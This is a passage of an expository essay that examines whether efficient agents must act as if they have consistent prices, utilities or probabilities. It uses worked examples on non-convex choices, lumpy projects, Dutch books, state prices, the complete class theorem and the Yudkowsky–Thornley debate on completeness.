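Now suppose Alice takes 10 apples and no oranges from the orchard. This is efficient, because she can't have any oranges without giving up some apple. But she could get one orange for about 0.05 of an apple, or a tenth of an orange for 0.0005 of an apple. These trades give her 20 and 200 oranges per apple, and the rate rises without limit as the trades get smaller. If oranges had any positive price, however low, a small enough trade would be worth making. So her choice only fits a price of zero for oranges, although we assumed that she wants them.

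Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, proposed a slightly stricter definition to exclude such cases. An efficient option is properly efficient if there is a fixed number M such that any other option that gives more of one good gives less of some other good, and the gain is at most M times that loss. No such M exists for Alice's 10 apples. Geoffrion thought such an option clearly undesirable for anyone who still wants more of the good on offer.

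He proved that any option that maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is properly efficient, whether or not the set is convex. M can be the number of goods times the largest ratio between two of the weights. If the set is convex and the benefits never grow at an increasing rate, then every properly efficient option also maximizes a weighted sum with strictly positive weights.

A second problem with zero weights is that maximizing the sum doesn't guarantee efficiency. Suppose another orchard offers Alice at most 10 apples, and she can have up to 4 oranges along with them. If oranges have a weight of zero, 10 apples and no oranges scores as high as 10 apples and 4 oranges, but it wastes the oranges. Che and colleagues solve this by maximizing in rounds. Each round maximizes a weighted sum among the options that tied for first in the previous round, and in the last round every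 weight is positive. They prove that, in a closed convex set, an option is Pareto-efficient exactly when it maximizes the sum in every round of some such series. Alice could first maximize apples and then, among the options with 10 apples, maximize the total amount of fruit.

In practice, zero weights matter much less than a lack of convexity. Geoffrion notes that, under mild conditions, the outcome of any improperly efficient choice is a limit of properly efficient ones. For example, 10 apples and no oranges is the limit of choices such as 9.99 apples and 0.45 oranges. Che and colleagues also show that positive weights are always enough when the option set has flat sides instead of curves, as it does when there are finitely many projects that each return a constant amount per dollar. The issue returns for agents that are only roughly efficient. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*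 (2025) finds that when weighted sums fit only approximately, positive weights again need a condition similar to Geoffrion's.

### When the options are lumps

Suppose a donor offers to build one of three clinics for Robert. A children's clinic would save 10 children, a clinic for the elderly would save 10 old people, and a general clinic would save 4 of each. Robert chooses the general clinic because he wants to treat both groups alike. He has wasted nothing, since each of the other clinics would save nobody in one of the groups.

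Let a child have weight c and an old person weight e. The clinics score 10c, 10e and 4c + 4e. The larger of 10c and 10e is always at least 5c + 5e, which is more than the general clinic scores. So the general clinic never ranks first, whatever the weights, even though it is Pareto-efficient. Such an option is called unsupported. The proof fails here because the three options don't form a convex set. A half-and-half mix of the two specialist clinics would save 5 of each, which is better than 4 of each, but the donor isn't offering it.

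Robert's preferences are coherent. He might rank clinics by the number saved in whichever group does worse, which is a consistent ranking. But he has no fixed exchange rate between children and old people. Yudkowsky is wrong in this case that Robert must either have one or be failing to save somebody he could have saved.

Gaps in the set don't always cause a problem. If the general clinic saved 6 of each, it would have the higher total when both weights are equal, 12 to 10, even though the donor still offers no mixtures.

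The same thing can happen when Robert cares only about the number of lives saved. Suppose he has $10 million. Project A costs $6 million and saves 7 people, B costs $5 million and saves 5.5 in expectation, and C costs $5 million and saves 5. He can't afford A together with either of the others. He saves the most people, 10.5, by funding B and C and rejecting A, even though A saves the most people per dollar.

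No price makes this plan the best one. A saves about 1.17 lives per million dollars and C saves 1, so any price high enough to rule out A also rules out C. The table lists all eight plans, including the ones Robert can't afford, with the prices at which each has the highest value of lives saved minus price times cost.

| Projects funded | Cost ($ million) | Lives saved | Prices that rank the plan first (lives per $ million) |
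|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.17 or more |
| A | 6 | 7 | 1.1 to 1.17 |
| A and B | 11 | 12.5 | 1 to 1.1 |
| A, B and C | 16 | 17.5 | 1 or less |
| B | 5 | 5.5 | No price |
| C | 5 | 5 | No price |
| B and C | 10 | 10.5 | No price |
| A and C | 11 | 12 | No price |

As the price falls, Robert adds the projects in order of lives per dollar, and his successive plans cost 0, 6, 11 and 16 million. None of them uses a budget of 10 million well. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* shows more generally that, for yes-or-no decisions about allocating capital, multipliers can find the best solution only if it is an extreme point, or corner, of a convex set.

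Yudkowsky knew about part of this problem. He notes that Robert may have to turn down an option that saves a hundred thousand people for $200 million, because he has only $100 million. He therefore limits the theorem to options that are "in some sense small enough or granular enough". This caveat is right, and it excludes projects A, B and C, which each cost at least half the budget.

Yudkowsky also considers a case where Robert has $4 million left after taking his other best opportunities. Robert can't afford an option that saves 15 people for $5 million, so he saves 8 people for $4 million instead. Yudkowsky thinks this part of the conclusion still holds, because Robert is buying the best options he can afford, as an agent with a consistent price would. But with projects A, B and C, an agent that buys the best option first will buy A and have $4 million left, which isn't enough for either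 of the others. It saves 7 people instead of 10.5. Buying the best options first is a good rule only if the leftover money can buy something worthwhile.

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and that mathematicians wouldn't call them proofs. The theorem exists for convex sets. For other sets, the question is how far an efficient agent can be from a consistent price.

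### Dividing projects and adding more of them

If Robert could fund any fraction of a project and get the same fraction of its benefit, his options would form a convex set. He would fund all of A and four-fifths of B, which would cost $10 million and save 11.4 people. The shadow price would then be 1.1 lives per million dollars, the rate for B, which he funds only in part. A saves more than that per million and C saves less, so a single price is consistent with all three funding decisions.

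This repair works for hours of nursing, which can be divided, but not for liver transplants, since four-fifths of a transplant saves nobody. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, mention that the fractions can also be probabilities of carrying out each plan, if the agent is willing to choose at random. The set can be non-convex even if Robert can spend any amount he likes on a project. For example, if the first half of the money achieves nothing and the second half achieves everything, half the money doesn't buy half the benefit.

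A more widely useful repair is to have many small projects. Suppose Robert has a thousand projects that would each save at most 10 people. He funds them in order of lives per dollar until the money runs out, partway through one project. If he could fund part of that project and get a proportional part of the benefit, he would save at least as many people as any real plan could. He can't, so he drops the project, which loses fewer than 10 lives. So a plan based on one price per life comes within 10 lives of the best possible, however many projects there are.

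The same reasoning limits how far the best plan can depart from a single price. Let λ be the rate of the project where the money ran out. The number of lives Robert saves falls short of what he could have saved with divisible projects by exactly the sum of three amounts. Each project he funds that isn't worth it at this price adds λ times its cost, minus the lives it saves. Each project he rejects that is worth it adds the lives it would have saved, minus λ times its cost. Unspent money adds λ times its amount. When he funded B and C, for example, λ was 1.1, so funding C added 0.5 and rejecting A added 0.4. The total is 0.9, the difference between 11.4 and 10.5.

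With the thousand projects, this total must be less than 10 lives if Robert is efficient. He can make odd choices about projects close to his price, but he can't often reject a much better one or accept a much worse one. So Yudkowsky's conclusion is approximately true here, with an error of at most the value of one project. Yudkowsky's example of saving a hundred thousand people for $200 million causes trouble because a bound equal to the value of such a large option is almost useless.

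Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, prove a more general version. They consider an agent that divides several resources among many projects, each with its own value and a chance of success that depends on what it gets. They replace each project's success curve with the nearest one that has no lumps, and bound the difference this makes. The bound doesn't depend on the number of projects. It has one term for each scarce resource, and with a single resource it is at most the value of the most valuable project.

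The bound can't be improved. If every project needs a full unit of the resource and the agent has slightly less than one unit, it can't complete any project, but in the smoothed problem it achieves almost one whole success.

The result is closely related to the Shapley–Folkman theorem in geometry. As Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont (2024) explain in *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman*, the sum of sets of any shape gets closer to being convex as more sets are added. The donor's clinics are a simple example. Robert wastes nothing by choosing the general clinic if the donor makes the offer only once. But if the donor makes the same offer twice and Robert chooses the general clinic both times, he saves 8 children and 8 old people, when one clinic of each specialist kind would have saved 10 children and 10 old people. The same swap works for any pair of general clinics, so if the donor makes the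 offer a hundred times and Robert cares only about the totals, he should build at most one general clinic.

Researchers disagreed from the start about how well this works in practice. Everett called his method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, and he reported that it succeeds in a surprising fraction of cases. He thought it especially suitable for dividing limited resources among independent activities. But a letter in the same journal, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, objected that in some simple situations without convexity, the method solves the problem for each price but gives no visible way to combine the answers into a reasonable approximation. Both claims can be true, as in the table, where every plan that a price picks out is the best for what it costs, but none is much use to someone with $10 million.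 Brooks and Geoffrion say that for many practical problems the right multipliers don't exist, but the approximation can be good if enough plans lie close to the boundary of the convex set.

Even with a great many projects, the price doesn't always determine what the agent should do. Suppose ten projects each cost $1 million and save one person, but only if fully funded. Robert has $9.5 million. At the shadow price of one life per million, all ten projects just break even, so the price gives him no reason to prefer any particular division of the money. But he saves nobody if he gives each project $950,000, and nine people if he funds nine projects in full. Udell and Boyd use an example like this to show that their bound applies only to some solutions of the smoothed problem, and they propose a randomized method for finding one.

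The repair depends on three conditions. The projects must be small compared with the total, and there must be many more of them than there are scarce resources, because each scarce resource adds to the bound. They must also be independent, so that their benefits add up. If a scanner and a technician are each useless without the other, Robert has to treat them as a single larger project.

### Scores that are not weighted sums

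If we allow other kinds of score, we can always describe an efficient agent as maximizing something. For the three clinics, the score could be the number of people saved in the worse-off group, which is 4 for the general clinic and 0 for the others.

The same method works for any efficient option x in any set. An option's score is the lowest number we get by subtracting the amount of each good in x from the amount in that option. The score of x is zero. Any other option that scored zero or more would have at least as much of every good as x and more of at least one, so x would not be efficient. Therefore x always has the highest score.

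Che and colleagues build a score of this general type from the weights in their successive rounds. *Definition and Characterization of Geoffrion Proper Efficiency for Real Vector Optimization* describes properly efficient options as the best options under weighted sums and also under Tchebycheff norms, which score an option by its largest weighted shortfall from a reference point.

These scores are useful for finding efficient options, but we learn almost nothing about the agent from them, because we construct them from what the agent chose, as Shah did when he gave a utility of 1 to whatever history an agent produced. Saying that some such score exists means only that the option was efficient. A non-linear score is informative only if we fix it in advance and use it for several choices. For example, if Robert ranks clinics by the number saved in the worse-off group, we can predict that he'll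 prefer a clinic that saves 5 children and 5 old people to one that saves 4 children and 20 old people.

### Which decisions are lumpy

Electricity networks involve both kinds of decision. Dubois-Taine and d'Aspremont describe an operator who has to meet a known demand for power in each of several periods. Each plant is either off or produces between a minimum and a maximum amount. Each period adds a separate constraint, because power produced at noon doesn't meet demand at midnight. A network usually has many more plants than periods, so the gap is small compared with the total cost and prices work well, but this would not be true of an island with two generators.

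Udell and Boyd consider a similar case, a communication network that can accept or refuse each of many data flows, where a flow is worth nothing unless it gets all the capacity it needs. With many flows and a modest number of links, a solution based on prices may be very close to the best one.

Health agencies in some countries, including Australia and England, judge new treatments by comparing their cost per unit of health with a threshold, much as Yudkowsky imagines Robert doing. This works as a rule for efficient spending only if the threshold equals the shadow price of the budget and each treatment is small compared with the budget. Gafni and Birch (2006), in *Incremental cost-effectiveness ratios (ICERs)*, argue that the thresholds in use give no useful information about whether new programs use resources efficiently, and that the approach has led to higher spending without evidence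 of an increase in total health. A threshold that is too generous would have this effect, because the agency would approve more treatments than its budget covers and would need money from elsewhere. Australia's advisory committee on medicines applied a lower threshold to new hepatitis C drugs because they would take up so much of the budget. A treatment that large displaces others that were well above the margin, so funding it changes the shadow price.

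For a household, food and electricity are granular, while a house, a degree or a major operation is lumpy, because it takes up much of what the household has and is rarely bought more than a few times. An observer can learn a lot about a household's prices from a year of grocery receipts, but much less from its choice of house. The same purchase can be granular for one buyer and lumpy for another. Johnny's transplant costs 1% of Robert's budget, so if Robert is efficient, his decision about it shows roughly what he'll pay to save a life. A small clinic with $1.5 million might turn down the same transplant because it needs $600,000 to keep its emergency room open. That refusal wouldn't show that the clinic values a life at less than $1,000,000.

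## Bets, uncertain outcomes and the probabilities that resource trades reveal

Robert and Alice already knew the value of their options. The same methods apply when an agent trades without knowing what will happen, if we count a dollar that arrives only if it rains as a different good from a dollar that arrives only if it stays dry. The agent's state price for rain is the amount it will pay now for one unit of the resource delivered only if it rains. If an agent never loses money for nothing and its state prices behave like probabilities, those prices can look like its beliefs.

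A bettor who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one worth a dollar on tails loses 30 cents however the coin lands. His prices can't be probabilities, because they add up to more than a dollar. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky applies the same numbers to apples. Someone offers the bettor 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. He values this offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so he accepts it and is certain to lose 0.2 apples. A person whose numbers for all the possible outcomes sum to 0.9 values 1.1 guaranteed apples at only 0.99, so he refuses to trade one apple for them.

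Mistakes about two events are harder to spot. In an example adapted from Yudkowsky, someone buys and sells three kinds of ticket on rain and a late train. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 60 cents. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains and the train is late costs 20 cents. A third ticket costs 70 cents and also pays $1 if it rains and the train is late, but the seller refunds the price if it stays dry. A trader sells this person ten tickets on rain and ten of the refundable ones, and buys ten of the 20-cent tickets. The trader makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the train is late. If the other two prices stay the same, the 20-cent ticket would have to cost 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 cents, to prevent this loss, which is the usual rule for conditional probability.

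### A sure loss or a list of state prices

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that someone who buys and sells tickets at a single price for each event avoids a sure loss exactly when the prices obey the rules of probability. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) gives a more general version that doesn't require equal buying and selling prices.

Suppose that exactly one of several possible states of the world will occur, and that a gamble assigns a gain or loss of money to each state. Suppose also that an agent accepts certain gambles, along with any small multiple of each and any sum of them. Then either some combination of these gambles loses money in every state, or there is a list of state prices, none negative and adding up to 1, at which no accepted gamble has a negative value. A gamble's value is the sum, over the states, of its payoff times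 the state price.

For a coin, let h be the state price of heads, so that the price of tails is 1 − h. The bettor who buys heads at 60 cents gains 40 cents on heads and loses 60 on tails, a gamble that has a non-negative value only if h is at least 0.6. His purchase of tails at 70 cents requires h to be at most 0.3. No h meets both conditions, so he is certain to lose money. The purchases of the cautious buyer, who will pay at most 40 cents for either ticket, only require h to lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

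The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem, like the earlier argument about weighted sums. Let K be the set of all gambles that the agent can reach by combining ones it accepts, and let N be the set of gambles that lose money in every state. Both sets are convex. If they overlap, the agent faces a sure loss. If they don't, the theorem gives weights, one per state and not all zero, and a number c such that the weighted sum of a gamble's payoffs is at least c for every gamble in K and at most c for every gamble in N.

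K contains the gamble that pays nothing, so c is at most zero. N contains gambles that lose as little as we like, so c is at least zero. Hence c is zero, so every gamble in K has a weighted sum of at least zero and every gamble in N has one of at most zero. No weight can be negative, because a gamble in N that lost a fortune in that state and a penny in every other would then have a positive weighted sum. Dividing the weights by their total gives the state prices. Conversely, if such prices exist, no gamble in K is a sure loss, because a sure loss would have a negative value at those prices.

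Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, describes how to do this with a pair of linear programs, which maximize or minimize a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. One searches for prices that fit the agent's bets, and the other for a combination of bets that guarantees a loss. Exactly one succeeds, and both can be run in a spreadsheet.

The cautious buyer's range from 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to the price gap in the cycle theorem. If he avoids sure losses, he has at least one list of state prices. To get a single list, we again need the stricter premise that he passes up no certain gain.

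### Prices for a plant and a licence

Economists call the version for financial markets the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Nau and McCardle illustrate it with a company that can build a plant for $104. Next year the plant will be worth $180 if conditions are good and $60 if they are bad. A share that costs $20 today will be worth $36 or $12 in the same conditions, and anyone can borrow or lend at 8%. Only one pair of state prices fits these figures. A dollar next year in good conditions costs 37.04 cents today, and a dollar in bad conditions costs 55.56 cents. Together they cost 92.59 cents, which is today's price for a certain dollar next year. (State prices sum to 1 only when nobody pays until the bet is settled.)

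The company can also buy a licence to wait a year and then build for $104 plus interest, a total of $112.32. In good conditions the licence will bring in $67.68, and in bad conditions the company won't build and will get nothing. At the state price for good conditions, the licence is worth $25.07 today.

Suppose the managers think good and bad conditions are equally likely. They expect the share to return 20%, so a conventional calculation discounts the licence's expected payoff at 20% and values it at $28.20. But the company can get the same payoffs by borrowing $31.33 and buying 2.82 shares, which takes $25.07 of its own money. If it pays $28.20 for the licence, it wastes about $3, whatever the chances of good conditions. To avoid this waste, the managers need to value the licence using the state prices, which correspond to a 40% chance of good conditions, even though they believe the chance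 is 50%.

### What a state price mixes together

Investors in this example pay only $20 for a share they expect to be worth $24 next year, even though $20 in the bank would grow to $21.60. One possible reason is that a dollar is worth more to them in bad conditions, when they are short of money, than in good ones.

For an expected utility maximizer, we can write this down exactly. Suppose it gives state s a probability p(s) and will have wealth w(s) if s occurs. An extra dollar in that state adds p(s) × u′(w(s)) to its expected utility, where u′ is its marginal utility, the rate at which utility rises with money. If it pays for tickets when the bet is settled, its state price for s is

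p(s) u′(w(s)) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the states.

The price equals the probability only if a dollar is worth the same to the agent in every state.

Suppose a farmer and an ice cream seller both trade tickets that pay $1 if the summer is dry. The farmer thinks the chance of a dry summer is 25%, but it would ruin his crop and make a dollar worth three times as much to him as in a wet one. His price for the ticket is (0.25 × 3) / (0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1), or 50 cents. The ice cream seller thinks the chance is 60%, but a dry summer would bring her so many customers that a dollar would be worth only two-thirds as much to her. Her price is (0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1), also 50 cents. A third person who has no stake in the weather and thinks the chance is 50% would quote the same price, so small bets on the weather could not distinguish the three.

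If people can trade freely, their prices will tend to converge. Suppose the farmer would at first pay 60 cents for a dry-summer ticket and the ice cream seller would pay 70 cents for a wet-summer one. Neither alone faces a sure loss, but a trader could sell one ticket to each for a total of $1.30 and owe only $1. The two could also trade with each other. Each dry-summer ticket the ice cream seller sold the farmer would make him less needy in a dry summer and her less flush, and they would gain from trading until their prices were equal. Nau and McCardle compare this to heat, which flows between bodies until their temperatures are equal.

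This causes trouble for anyone who wants to measure beliefs. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, a 1988 paper by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), considers three ways to get a probability from an expert: lotteries, scoring rules (which pay according to how accurate the stated probability turns out to be) and promissory notes (which pay if the event happens). If the expert's utility is linear in money, so that every dollar is worth the same, all three give the expert's true probability. If it isn't, lotteries still work as long as the expert has no other stake in the event, but the other two also need very small payments. When the expert does have a stake, as the farmer does, none of the three is reliable.

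According to Nau and McCardle, Kadane and Winkler called it "startling and unreasonable" that agents in a market should all reveal the same probabilities. Nau and McCardle are less worried, because they think economic rationality doesn't require separating beliefs from preferences. *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities* (Nau, 1995) supports this with a result about a decision maker whose small gambles reveal only the distorted probabilities. Those gambles are still enough to find the decision that maximizes her utility, because it is the one that avoids a sure loss.

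That is enough for the agent to decide what to do now, but predicting what it will do later is harder for an observer. If the farmer installs irrigation and no longer has anything to lose from a dry summer, his price will fall from 50 cents to 25, though he has learned nothing about the weather. The ice cream seller's price won't change.

### Small bets and large ones

The theorem also assumes that an agent who would accept each of two gambles separately will accept both together. De Finetti called this additivity the foundation of the whole treatment, but it is reasonable only for small stakes. Someone with $100 whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth will accept a fair coin toss that wins her 6 cents or loses her 5, but she won't accept the same bet multiplied by a thousand, which wins $60 or loses $50. Her state prices describe the bets she'll take near her present position, and they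 change as she takes more of them. Nau and McCardle use this point against the economist Menahem Yaari, who had argued that an agent must be risk-neutral to avoid sure losses. In their view, the agent need only appear risk-neutral, relative to some list of probabilities, when the stakes are small enough.

Many agents that don't maximize expected utility pass this test. In Daniel Ellsberg's paradox, people prefer to bet on an urn whose mix of colors they know over one whose mix they don't, and no single set of probabilities explains their choices. Nau (2025) models such people by their state prices and by how those prices change with their holdings. At any one moment, their prices are consistent and they lose nothing on small bets. They differ from expected utility maximizers in how their prices change.

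Yudkowsky tries to show that such departures also cost money, using Maurice Allais's paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No expected utility maximizer can have both preferences, because the second pair of gambles is a 50% chance of playing the first pair.

Suppose a man has both preferences, and a switch is set to A, a certain $1 million, rather than B, a 90% chance of $5 million. In one minute someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads he gets nothing, and if it lands tails he gets whichever gamble the switch is set to. Before the toss, A gives him a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to switch to B. The coin lands tails. Now A would give him a certain $1 million, so he pays another penny to switch back. He would have been two cents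 better off leaving the switch alone.

As with circular preferences, he can avoid wasting money by looking ahead and refusing to pay the first penny, or by sticking with B after the toss, in which case he has paid one penny for something he wanted.

### Decision rules that waste nothing

Yudkowsky calls these demonstrations a glimpse of the general idea. As far as he understands it, the real argument is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, which he says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. The theorem concerns an agent that has to act without knowing which state the world is in. It involves no traders or bets, and the agent fails by being wasteful rather than by being exploited.

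Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) explains when a decision rule is admissible. A decision rule assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. A loss is a number for how bad an action is in a given state. A rule's risk in a state is its average loss there over the possible observations. A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk that is at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. Admissibility is therefore Pareto-efficiency with states in place of goods.

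For example, a doctor has a test for a disease. It is positive for 80% of people who have the disease and for 10% of people who don't. Leaving an ill patient untreated has a loss of 10, treating a healthy one has a loss of 2, and there is no loss otherwise. The doctor has four possible rules. A Bayes rule has the lowest average risk for some prior, which assigns a probability to each state before the agent observes anything. The last column gives the priors that make each rule a Bayes rule.

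| Rule | Risk if the patient is ill | Risk if the patient is well | Prior chance of illness that ranks the rule first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 10 | 0 | 2.4% or less |
| Treat if the test is positive | 2 | 0.2 | 2.4% to 47% |
| Always treat | 0 | 2 | 47% or more |
| Treat if the test is negative | 8 | 1.8 | None |

Treating only people who test negative is inadmissible, because treating only those who test positive has a lower risk in both states. The other three rules are admissible, and each is best for some range of priors.

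The complete class theorem generalizes this. If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and the agent may choose between rules at random, then a rule is admissible exactly when it is a Bayes rule for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. The proof is the same as for weighted sums, because choosing at random makes the set of possible risks convex. The weights become the prior, and they can all be positive because the set comes from mixing finitely many rules and so has flat sides.

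With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayes rules. Suppose a surveyor measures the height of a point relative to sea level, her errors follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and her loss is the square of her report's error. Reporting the measurement as it stands is admissible, and its risk is 1 at every height. If her prior is a bell curve centred on zero with variance v, her best report is v/(v + 1) times the measurement. This approaches the plain measurement as v grows, but no prior makes the plain measurement exactly the best report, because such a prior would have to be spread evenly over all heights from minus infinity to infinity and couldn't add up to 1.

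Demski prefers this theorem to Dutch books and money pumps. He objects that those arguments criticize an agent's real decisions by pointing to hypothetical games about money, and he sees no reason to care about consistency with a thought experiment. By contrast, if a doctor uses an inadmissible rule, we can show her a better one for the decision she actually faces.

He also points out that the theorem doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about the states. If we replace the states with people and the losses with how badly each person does, the same proof shows that an efficient group decision maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities. The weights are then shares of influence, not beliefs, much like the weights that Robert put on children and old people. Even when the agent is uncertain about the states, the weights are beliefs only if we have the losses right. If leaving an ill patient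 untreated has a loss of 20 instead of 10, the same choice fits prior odds of illness that are half as high. An observer learns only the product of the prior odds and the loss, as with state prices.

### What randomizing assumes

The theorem fails without the easily overlooked assumption that the agent may choose at random. Suppose either the north river or the south river will flood a district, and an official has enough sandbags for one bank. With all the sandbags on the north bank, the district loses no houses if the north river floods and six if the south river does. With all of them on the south bank, it loses six if the north river floods and none if the south river does. If he splits them, it loses four whichever river floods.

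The three plans have losses of (0, 6), (6, 0) and (4, 4), so none is better than another in both states. But no prior makes splitting the sandbags the best plan. At least one of the two rivers has a 50% or greater chance of flooding, and putting all the sandbags there loses at most three houses on average, while splitting always loses four. Splitting is therefore an unsupported option, like the general clinic.

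If the official tosses a fair coin to choose the bank, his average loss is three houses whichever river floods. His risks are then (3, 3), so splitting is inadmissible. The theorem still holds, but he actually loses either no houses or six. If he thinks an even chance of losing none or six is worse than losing four for certain, he has no reason to toss the coin, and he gives up nothing he wants by splitting the sandbags.

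The coin helps only an agent that already values a gamble at its average loss. Statisticians often guarantee this by measuring loss in units of utility, so that the agent cares about the average by definition. This is legitimate, but the theorem then can't justify the assumption that the agent values gambles this way. In the finite case, the theorem shows that an agent that wastes nothing and treats known chances as expected utility theory requires also treats unknown chances that way.

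Demski sees the problem and sketches a way round it. He treats the coin as part of the world, so that "north floods, heads" and "north floods, tails" are separate states and the agent doesn't need probabilities for the coin. He then argues that whenever an agent violates independence, the condition that Allais's subjects break, its plan can be improved without losing anything in any state. To recover utilities, he relies on a theorem by Marcus Pivato about separable preferences. Preferences are separable if the way an agent ranks plans that differ only in some states doesn't depend on what happens in the others.

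The sandbag example shows how much depends on this condition. If the coin's outcome is treated as part of the state of the world, tossing the coin no longer beats splitting the sandbags, because the official does worse than splitting if the coin sends them south and the north river floods. Both plans are then admissible. An official who judges each plan by its worst case will split, and his preferences are not separable. Separability is close to the sure-thing principle, which Cubitt and Sugden could derive from immunity to money pumps only by adding further conditions.

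Repeated decisions can replace the coin, as they did with the donor's clinics, and the argument then needs no assumption about the agent's attitude to chance. If the same river will flood a hundred such districts, the official loses 400 houses by splitting the sandbags everywhere, but only 300 by protecting the north bank in fifty districts and the south bank in the rest. So an agent that makes many small decisions and cares only about the total does have to act roughly as if it had a prior.

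### The argument over completeness

In 2023 Yudkowsky defended the complete class theorem in an online exchange with the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who had argued that no theorem shows that agents must either maximize expected utility or choose something worse than they could have had. Thornley granted that the complete class theorem is about this kind of waste, but objected that it applies only to agents whose preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, meaning that any small improvement to either outcome would settle the choice. Without complete preferences, Thornley argued, we can't assign a real number to each loss, so the proof has no points to separate with a hyperplane.

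Yudkowsky replied that a money pump could supply what was missing. He would rule out circular preferences with the usual pump. If an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and he didn't expect the agent to object because it had no preference either way. He said that this, together with the complete class theorem, gave at least one coherence theorem.

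Suppose an agent can't compare a painting with a photograph album, and still can't if the painting has a scratch. Yudkowsky's trader swaps the painting for the album and then the album for a scratched version of the painting, which the agent likes less than the original. Thornley answered that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It then keeps the album, without acting against any of its preferences, because it has none between the album and the scratched painting. He added that money pumps of this kind rule out only cycles, and having no cycles is a weaker condition than transitivity.

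Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated. Otherwise, he suggested, one might as well point to a rock and say that the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, and that his own example could involve an arbitrarily powerful agent.

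Thornley is right about what the theorem assumes, and Yudkowsky's pump works only on agents that accept every swap they don't mind. But the guarantee for Thornley's policy has conditions too. When another participant asked, Thornley agreed that it holds for an agent that knows in advance which trades it will be offered and can reason backwards from the last one. And even if a trader could force an agent to compare every pair of outcomes, the agent would have only a ranking of the losses in each state. The official with the sandbags already has such a ranking, since he always prefers to lose fewer houses, but he can still refuse to toss the coin.

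## What the resource must be like

The results so far involved losses of pennies, apples, lives and houses, all of which work well as measures in small examples. Wentworth calls money a measuring stick of utility because more of it is better, all else equal, and amounts of it add, as distances along a straight line do. The proofs also require that the units be interchangeable and small, that the agent not care how it spends them, and that their worth not depend on what it trades them for. If a good lacks any of these six properties, an agent can quote inconsistent prices in it without losing anything it wants.

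### More is better

A traveler on his way home has 40 euros in coins, and no bank at home will change them. At the airport he can pay a euro each time he trades round a cycle of pizza toppings and be no worse off in any way he cares about. The prices he would pay are a very poor measure of how much he values things, because he would pay forty euros for a coffee as readily as one. Robert, the hospital administrator, is in the same position if his budget covers every project worth funding and he can't keep the rest. The shadow price of money is then zero, and he can throw away what is left over without saving fewer people.

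The resource must stay scarce across all the trades the argument considers. The agent doesn't have to want it for its own sake. For Robert, it is enough that another dollar would save somebody.

It also matters who holds the resource. A retreating army may burn its own fuel depot rather than leave it for the enemy. Some people care how rich they are compared with their neighbors, and would give up a dollar to make a rival lose two. For these agents, having more is better only if we keep everyone else's holdings fixed.

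### Amounts add

The cycle theorem sums the amounts of the resource that an agent gives up round a loop, so it must be possible to add those amounts. Minutes in a taxi can be added, but risks of death can't, because two independent risks of 10% make a total risk of 19%, not 20%. Changing the scale solves this problem. Chances of survival multiply, so their logarithms add, as the logarithms of exchange rates did.

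More seriously, the agent's valuations may not add even when the amounts do. Henry Kyburg raised this objection to Dutch books in 1978, and Frederic Schick pressed it in 1986 in a paper on Dutch books and money pumps. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) gives the example of a man who has $2. The bus home costs $1, but he would rather take a cab, which costs $6. He will risk $1 on a fair die to win $6 if it shows a five, and he will risk $1 on the same terms on a six. He won't take both bets, because if he lost both he would have to walk.

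Suppose he will never risk his bus fare, so he will pay $1 for either ticket and only $1 for both. A trader plans to sell him the tickets one at a time for $1 each and buy the pair back for $1, which would leave the man a dollar poorer whatever the die shows. The plan fails at the second sale because, once the man has bought one ticket, his only remaining dollar is his bus fare. His prices for "five", "six" and "five or six" are all the same, so they can't be probabilities, yet nobody can use them to make him lose money for certain.

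Armendt separates two equations that the trader's plan needs. A ticket on five and a ticket on six together pay exactly what one ticket on "five or six" pays, so anyone who values the pair differently from the single ticket is inconsistent, because they have given one thing two values. But the plan also needs the pair to be worth the sum of what the two tickets are worth separately, and consistency doesn't require this. People often value a combination of goods at more or less than the sum of its parts.

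The same objection applies to money pumps. An agent that values a series of trades as a whole has no reason to accept the last trade in the loop just because it would have accepted that trade on its own.

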